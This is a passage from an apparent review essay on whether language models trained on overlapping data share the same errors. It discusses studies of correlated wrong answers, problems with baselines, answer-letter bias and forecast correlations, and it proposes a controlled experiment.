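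This confirms that some of the largest developers draw on public sources, but it does not show how many pages their training sets share. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers that name Common Crawl do not say which snapshots they used. The form has a field for the websites a developer crawled, but no developer had listed them. Two companies that both name Common Crawl could therefore have trained on many of the same pages or only a few, depending on which snapshots they used and which pages they kept.

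The information on size is also vague. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, writes that developers choose from three size bands. The middle band covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band everything above that. Of 11 summaries, six were in the top band and five in the middle one. xAI's Grok 4.5 was in the same band as an open model with 3 billion parameters.

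AIAL gives its best grades to smaller open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries it has graded mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Readers can use the disclosures to identify a common source, but not to calculate the overlap.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will tend to fail the same people. They were concerned with decisions such as hiring, where an applicant might be rejected by every employer because all use similar software. Even an exact measure of the overlap between training sets would not show whether it makes models fail in the same way.

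They measured this by comparing how often all the models fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

H = P(all models fail) / (F₁ × F₂ × ... × F_k)

F₁ to F_k are the failure rates of the k models. If two models each fail 20% of people independently, both fail the same 4% of people, and H is 1. If they still each fail 20% but both fail the same 10%, H is 2.5.

To test the effect of data, Bommasani and colleagues used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US census data on 3.6 million people. Each model in a group had a different task. With the census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance.

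In the "fixed" condition, the researchers trained all the models on records of the same people. In the "disjoint" condition, they trained each model on records of a different group of people, drawn at random from the same dataset. Every model had the same number of training examples in both conditions. The researchers repeated the experiment with four types of model and averaged the results over 25 trials.

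Models trained on data from the same people usually had more failures in common than models trained on data from different people, although individual error rates were almost the same. This is good evidence that sharing data can cause shared errors, because the experiment changed little else. But the effect was not consistent, and in some cases the models trained on different people had as many failures in common or more.

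The two conditions also converged as the training sets grew. Large random samples from the same population closely resemble each other, so models trained on them learn much the same patterns. This suggests that two developers with no web pages in common could still train models with similar weaknesses if their pages come from similar parts of the web. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to language models, because Bommasani and colleagues tested simple models on tables of personal data, not models trained on trillions of words.

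### Mixed results for shared models

Bommasani and colleagues then tested the effects of adapting the same pretrained model to different tasks. For images, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. They compared this with training new models on the celebrity photographs alone.

The models trained from scratch shared the most failures, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that these models all picked up peculiarities of the small photograph collection, and that the adapted models were less likely to do so because CLIP's training was much broader. If so, a large common training set can sometimes reduce shared errors by replacing a narrower one.

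For text, they adapted a language model called RoBERTa in three ways. Training only a small classifier on top, with RoBERTa's own parameters unchanged, produced the most shared failures. Adjusting all the parameters produced fewer, as the hypothesis predicts. But adjusting only 0.08% of them gave about the same result as adjusting them all, so the share of parameters that models have in common poorly predicts shared failures. The text experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it can't show whether using RoBERTa increased shared failures.

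### When separate training data would help

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines the problem mathematically and distinguishes mistakes caused by the training sample from those caused by randomness in training, such as the model's random starting values. Retraining on the same data can correct mistakes caused by randomness, because a new run may turn out differently, but it does little to correct those caused by the sample.

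Suppose a model trained on a random sample has a probability q of getting a particular case wrong. If k developers train on independent samples, the probability that all of their models get it wrong is q^k. For three developers and a q of 20%, that is 0.8%. If they all train on the same sample and the mistake comes entirely from that sample, the probability is still 20%.

Rare information is the clearest example. If a fact appears in a fraction p of documents, a random sample of n documents misses it with probability:

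(1 − p)^n

If a fact appears in one of every million documents, a random sample of a million documents will miss it about 37% of the time. Three independent samples will all miss it about 5% of the time. But if three developers train on the same sample, all their models will lack the fact about 37% of the time. Similarly, the training sets of developers who rely on Common Crawl can all lack the pages its crawler never fetched.

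Independent samples don't help if nearly every sample leads to the same mistake. If most web pages repeat a false claim, q may be close to 1, which would make q^k close to 1 too. Developers would then need different sources or a way to correct the claim, rather than different pages from the same source. Cohen and colleagues did not test their theory on language models, and their main results concern yes-or-no classification with correctly labeled examples.

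### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered incorrectly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement on right answers, which good models will have anyway.

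| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while those on Helm have four.

More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing a basic design matter more, adding about seven and eight points respectively.

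Shared errors can cause practical problems. Developers often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that a grader gives too much credit to weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably rejected correctly, though, because they were unsuited to the job.

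The study shows clearly that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but it does not show that training data are the reason. The reported regression includes company, design, size and accuracy, but no measure of shared text. Company and design may partly stand in for shared text, since one company often reuses its data and models with the same design may come from the same pretrained model.

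A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but such close agreement suggests that they have much more in common than training on similar web text.

### Faulty and difficult questions

Models can also choose the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. This could explain why better models agree more. For example, suppose 3% of a test's questions have a faulty key, and two good models both answer those questions correctly. On all other questions, suppose their mistakes are independent and each model, when wrong, chooses randomly among three wrong answers.

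If each model scores 60%, questions with faulty answer keys make up about 18% of those marked wrong for both models, and the models give the same answer on 45% of that group. If each scores 90%, faulty questions make up about 86% of the group, and agreement rises to 90%. The models in this example share real mistakes only by chance. Nobody has shown that faulty keys cause the trend on Helm, but even a few can greatly increase measured agreement once models are accurate.

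Differences in question difficulty create a similar problem for measures that count how often models are right or wrong together. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and half the test is hard. Each scores 50%, so a calculation based only on their scores predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong half the time. The actual figure is 82%, even if their answers to each question are independent.

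*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examined how much this matters. Nikhil Garg, who had also worked on the 2025 study, and his coauthors analyzed nearly the same leaderboard data using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every possible answer as a separate item, which also allowed for wrong answers that are unusually tempting.

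Accounting for question difficulty removed much of the excess agreement. For some pairs of models, a strong positive correlation became slightly negative. One interpretation is that the models are much less alike than earlier studies suggested, and that their errors coincide because the same questions are hard for all of them.

But a question may be hard for every model because they all lack the same information or have read the same false claim. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the effect the researchers want to measure. Jo and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they changed which models they included. With only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method treated whatever those models all got wrong as difficult. When they added other companies' models, the similarities between OpenAI's models became visible.

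They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so there is no single correct amount of "excess" agreement. The 33% baseline on Helm is how often random wrong answers would match, but it doesn't account for difficulty or tempting answers. The stricter baseline accounts for both, but it may hide mistakes that all the models learned from the same text.

### A preference for the letter A

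Some apparent similarities come from the format of the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Such groups might show that some models lack a piece of knowledge that all the questions in the group require.

The largest pattern beyond general ability came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, chose A in 81% of its replies, so it did well on questions whose correct answer was A, which made those questions seem to require the same knowledge. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content of the question. Removing the model greatly weakened the pattern.

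Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in all four positions. A model that guesses has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test, whatever letter it prefers. Only a weak pattern remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Such models may fail together because of shared training data, but Ali did not test this.

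This doesn't refute Kim and colleagues' result, because Ali looked at which questions models got wrong, not which wrong answers they chose, and used far fewer models. Ali's method would also have missed many moderate effects. But two models that choose A whenever they are unsure will often give the same wrong answer, so studies of shared errors should change the order of the options.

### Correlated forecasts

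Forecasts avoid the problem of answer letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Some models' training text might already have included the outcomes, so Spiro also calculated the correlations without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with high confidence. The average rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

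Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like one forecaster, noting that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But the measure makes a high correlation likely, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half the outcomes are yes and two forecasters give numbers that have nothing to do with each other or with the outcomes. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between their errors is:

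0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, so two unrelated forecasters would have a higher correlation than any pair of models in the study. The models may well have similar biases, but the correlations alone don't show it. A better comparison would apply the same measure to individual people answering the same questions.

Spiro also compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Metaculus users' forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only five topics and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

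### Similar designs and similar later training

Spiro lists overlapping web text, similar post-training and similar network designs as possible causes of shared errors, and leaves it to future work to separate their effects. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so the same patterns may be hard for them to learn, whatever text they train on. Developers also use similar methods to train models to be helpful, which could make the models overconfident about the same things.

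Post-training can link models more directly if a developer fine-tunes its model on a rival's answers. Mansour and Heckel found that a classifier had unusual trouble telling GPT-4o's responses from DeepSeek-V3's on prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection of instructions. They suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's responses to those prompts. If so, the two models could share mistakes that did not come from the web pages used for pretraining.

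Accuracy can't separate these causes either. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens from different corpora. On an easy set of school science questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 73.7% and the one trained on DCLM scored 70.2%. The share of questions that both models got wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 26%, and would be about 8% if their mistakes were independent. Only the answers to individual questions could show how many mistakes they have in common.

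### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the overlap in pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. Bommasani and colleagues came closest, but they used small models and tables of data. Banko and Brill's 2001 comparison of algorithms can't show the effect of overlap either, because the algorithms always shared their training text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models from scratch under controlled conditions, but it tests whether a classifier can tell the models' writing apart, not whether they make the same mistakes.

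A direct test would train pairs of models with the same design, size and number of training tokens. One pair would share all of its training documents, another half, and a third none. The two models in each pair would start from different random values, and the researchers would repeat the training several times to measure ordinary variation. They would then compare the models' wrong answers before any post-training.

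The experiment should also include pairs of models trained on different kinds of sources. If models trained on two samples of Common Crawl make the same mistakes even when the samples share no pages, reducing overlap within the archive will do little to make their errors differ. Using books or a separate crawl might help more, but the researchers would have to account for differences in quality, since a better corpus also changes how many questions a model gets wrong.

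A small version of the test could use a hundred models like Mansour and Heckel's, which have 160 million parameters and each took about 3 × 10^18 operations to train. Together they would need less than a thousandth of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher. But models this small get many questions wrong because they have learned very little, so researchers would have to repeat the test at larger sizes before applying the result to the models people use.
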